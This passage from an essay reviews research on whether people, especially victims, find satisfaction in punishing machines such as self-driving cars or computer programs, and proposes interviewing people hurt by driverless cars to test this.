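The kind of punishment may matter too. Ungless and colleagues point out that people don't see being turned off as inherently harmful, so a victim might not regard deletion as a punishment. They describe an earlier study by Waytz and others that treated destroying a self-driving car as equivalent to punishing an engineer or fining a company, but it is unknown whether the public sees it that way. Ungless and colleagues also note that bad feelings can last long after a harmful technology has been withdrawn.

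The larger problem is that nearly all the participants were strangers judging invented cases, often for less than a dollar. Awad and colleagues defend the method by arguing that hypothetical stories mislead researchers more about how people would act themselves than about how they judge others. This is a fair defence for studies of what the public thinks of a crash, but it does not extend to victims, who are judging something that happened to them.

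An older experiment put participants closer to a victim's position. According to Ungless and colleagues, Ferdig and Mishra had a computer program give people an unfair share of a fund. Participants gave up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. This is the best evidence here for Mulligan's view, because the machine had treated the participants badly and they paid to punish it. But losing part of a reward is very different from losing a leg, and the experiment does not prove that punishing the computer made participants feel better.

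Since researchers can't injure people for an experiment, they could interview people whom driverless cars have already hurt, before and after a regulator acts. They could ask whether disabling the cars satisfied them more than compensation, an apology or a public finding against the company.
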